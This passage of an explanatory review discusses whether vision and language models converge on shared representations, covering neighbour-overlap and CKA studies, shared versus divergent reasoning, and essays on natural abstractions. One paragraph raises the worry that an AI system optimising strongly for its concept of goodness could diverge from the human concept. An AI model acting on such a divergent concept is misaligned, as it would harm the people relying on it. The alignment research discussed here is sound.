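The neighbourhoods may also be less local than they seem. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in a collection that small, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may just be some other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When closer matches are available, the nearest neighbour in the vision network might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car.

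Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collection, so agreement remained possible. Overlap between images and text also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept counting the nearest 1% as neighbours (150,000 out of 15 million). Images and text therefore lead to similar broad categories but different arrangements within them.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Longer captions brought the language and vision models closer, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Better language models didn't close the gap either. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models fell so far below the 2024 trend that their own average predicted their scores better than the trend did. The trend partly held on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Koepke and colleagues kept the vision networks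 fixed, so they didn't test what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than the Platonic one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, make a similar point by arranging the possible standards of agreement in a lattice. The Platonic claim is at the top, while neighbour overlap, the main evidence for it, is near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structure doesn't show that two models represent the same reality. It suggests that a stronger hypothesis may have to include what the models use their representations for.

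### Similar representations, different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

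Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They conclude that models share a way of encoding the input but not a way of reasoning about it.

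The contrast between early and late layers is large, but its cause is less certain. Late layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so some of the divergence may come from the form of the output. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. It does not calibrate its scores as Gröger and colleagues recommend. Untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612, so a high score is not by itself evidence that the models have learned the same thing.

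The similarity between models also depended on how difficult the problems were. In the three subjects other than mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, although the difference was negligible for common sense. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This would fit the idea that learners converge where few economical rules exist, but Usama and Chang proposed the explanation after seeing the result. The modular addition networks also show that circuits of different sizes can implement the same exact rule.

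### Agreement that depends on shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes that learners converge on similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, but that the result may also depend on features they happen to share. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because the same shape suits fast swimming. Squid hunt in the same water but lack the backbone these animals share, and their bodies look quite different.

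The essay treats compression as one of the most universal pressures on learners, because computation always uses resources. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ quantities, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Any learner in the same physical world might therefore arrive at the idea of an object. Other abstractions would depend on the learner's scale and sensors. People deal mostly with things measured in metres, seconds and kilograms, and an animal that relies on sonar or smell has different data to compress. A learner would have to learn concepts such as money and promises from people.

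Architecture also matters. The essay contrasts ordinary image classifiers, which adversarial examples easily fool, with multi-resolution ones, whose remaining errors reportedly make more sense to people. On this view, learners do agree on ordinary inputs, but that agreement may fail under strong optimisation. The main concern in the essay is that a language model's concept of goodness might match the human one in most situations but diverge from it when an AI system optimises strongly for it.

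One commenter replied that the natural abstraction hypothesis relies only on the nearly universal pressures to predict well and to save time and space, so learners with different sensors should still share many abstractions. The commenter doubted that the human concept of goodness is one of these shared abstractions. If the commenter is right, the two hypotheses differ mainly in how many abstractions they predict will depend on narrower pressures.

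So far the experiments support the weaker hypothesis. Representations of images and text do agree, but only coarsely, and much of that agreement may come from overlapping internet data. This doesn't refute Wentworth, who never claimed that every fine distinction is natural. A fairer test of his version would check whether the categories that networks share satisfy mediation and redundancy, which none of these similarity studies did.

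### When one good feature is enough

Even learners with the same data and costs may keep different abstractions if several would suffice. *Take 5*, a blog post from December 2022, calls this the problem of laziness. Once a network has found one way to solve a problem, gradient starvation leaves little training signal for learning another, so its abstractions may depend on its starting weights. An ideal compressor would also stop at one sufficient feature, which could be any of the equally short ones.

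The post distinguishes useful abstractions from those a task requires. A network that lacks a required abstraction will have a high loss, so training keeps pushing the network to learn it. The post predicts that "discrete object" is required but "human values" is not, because there are often several equally good ways to model people.

Wentworth replied that he meant something between the two. He had in mind abstractions that systems converge on under local selection pressures, as in evolution and gradient descent, which proceed by small improvements. This excludes abstractions that such a search is unlikely to reach, like the ten-position parity rule.

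The pressure from many tasks that Huh and colleagues describe partly counters the tendency to settle for the easiest rule. In the experiment with stars and moons, several rules fitted every training picture, so different learners could have learned different ones. Pictures with the shapes in new places would rule out rules based on location, and pictures with shapes of new sizes would rule out rules based on the number of white pixels. Fewer rules would fit all of these pictures, so learners trained on them would have fewer ways to differ.
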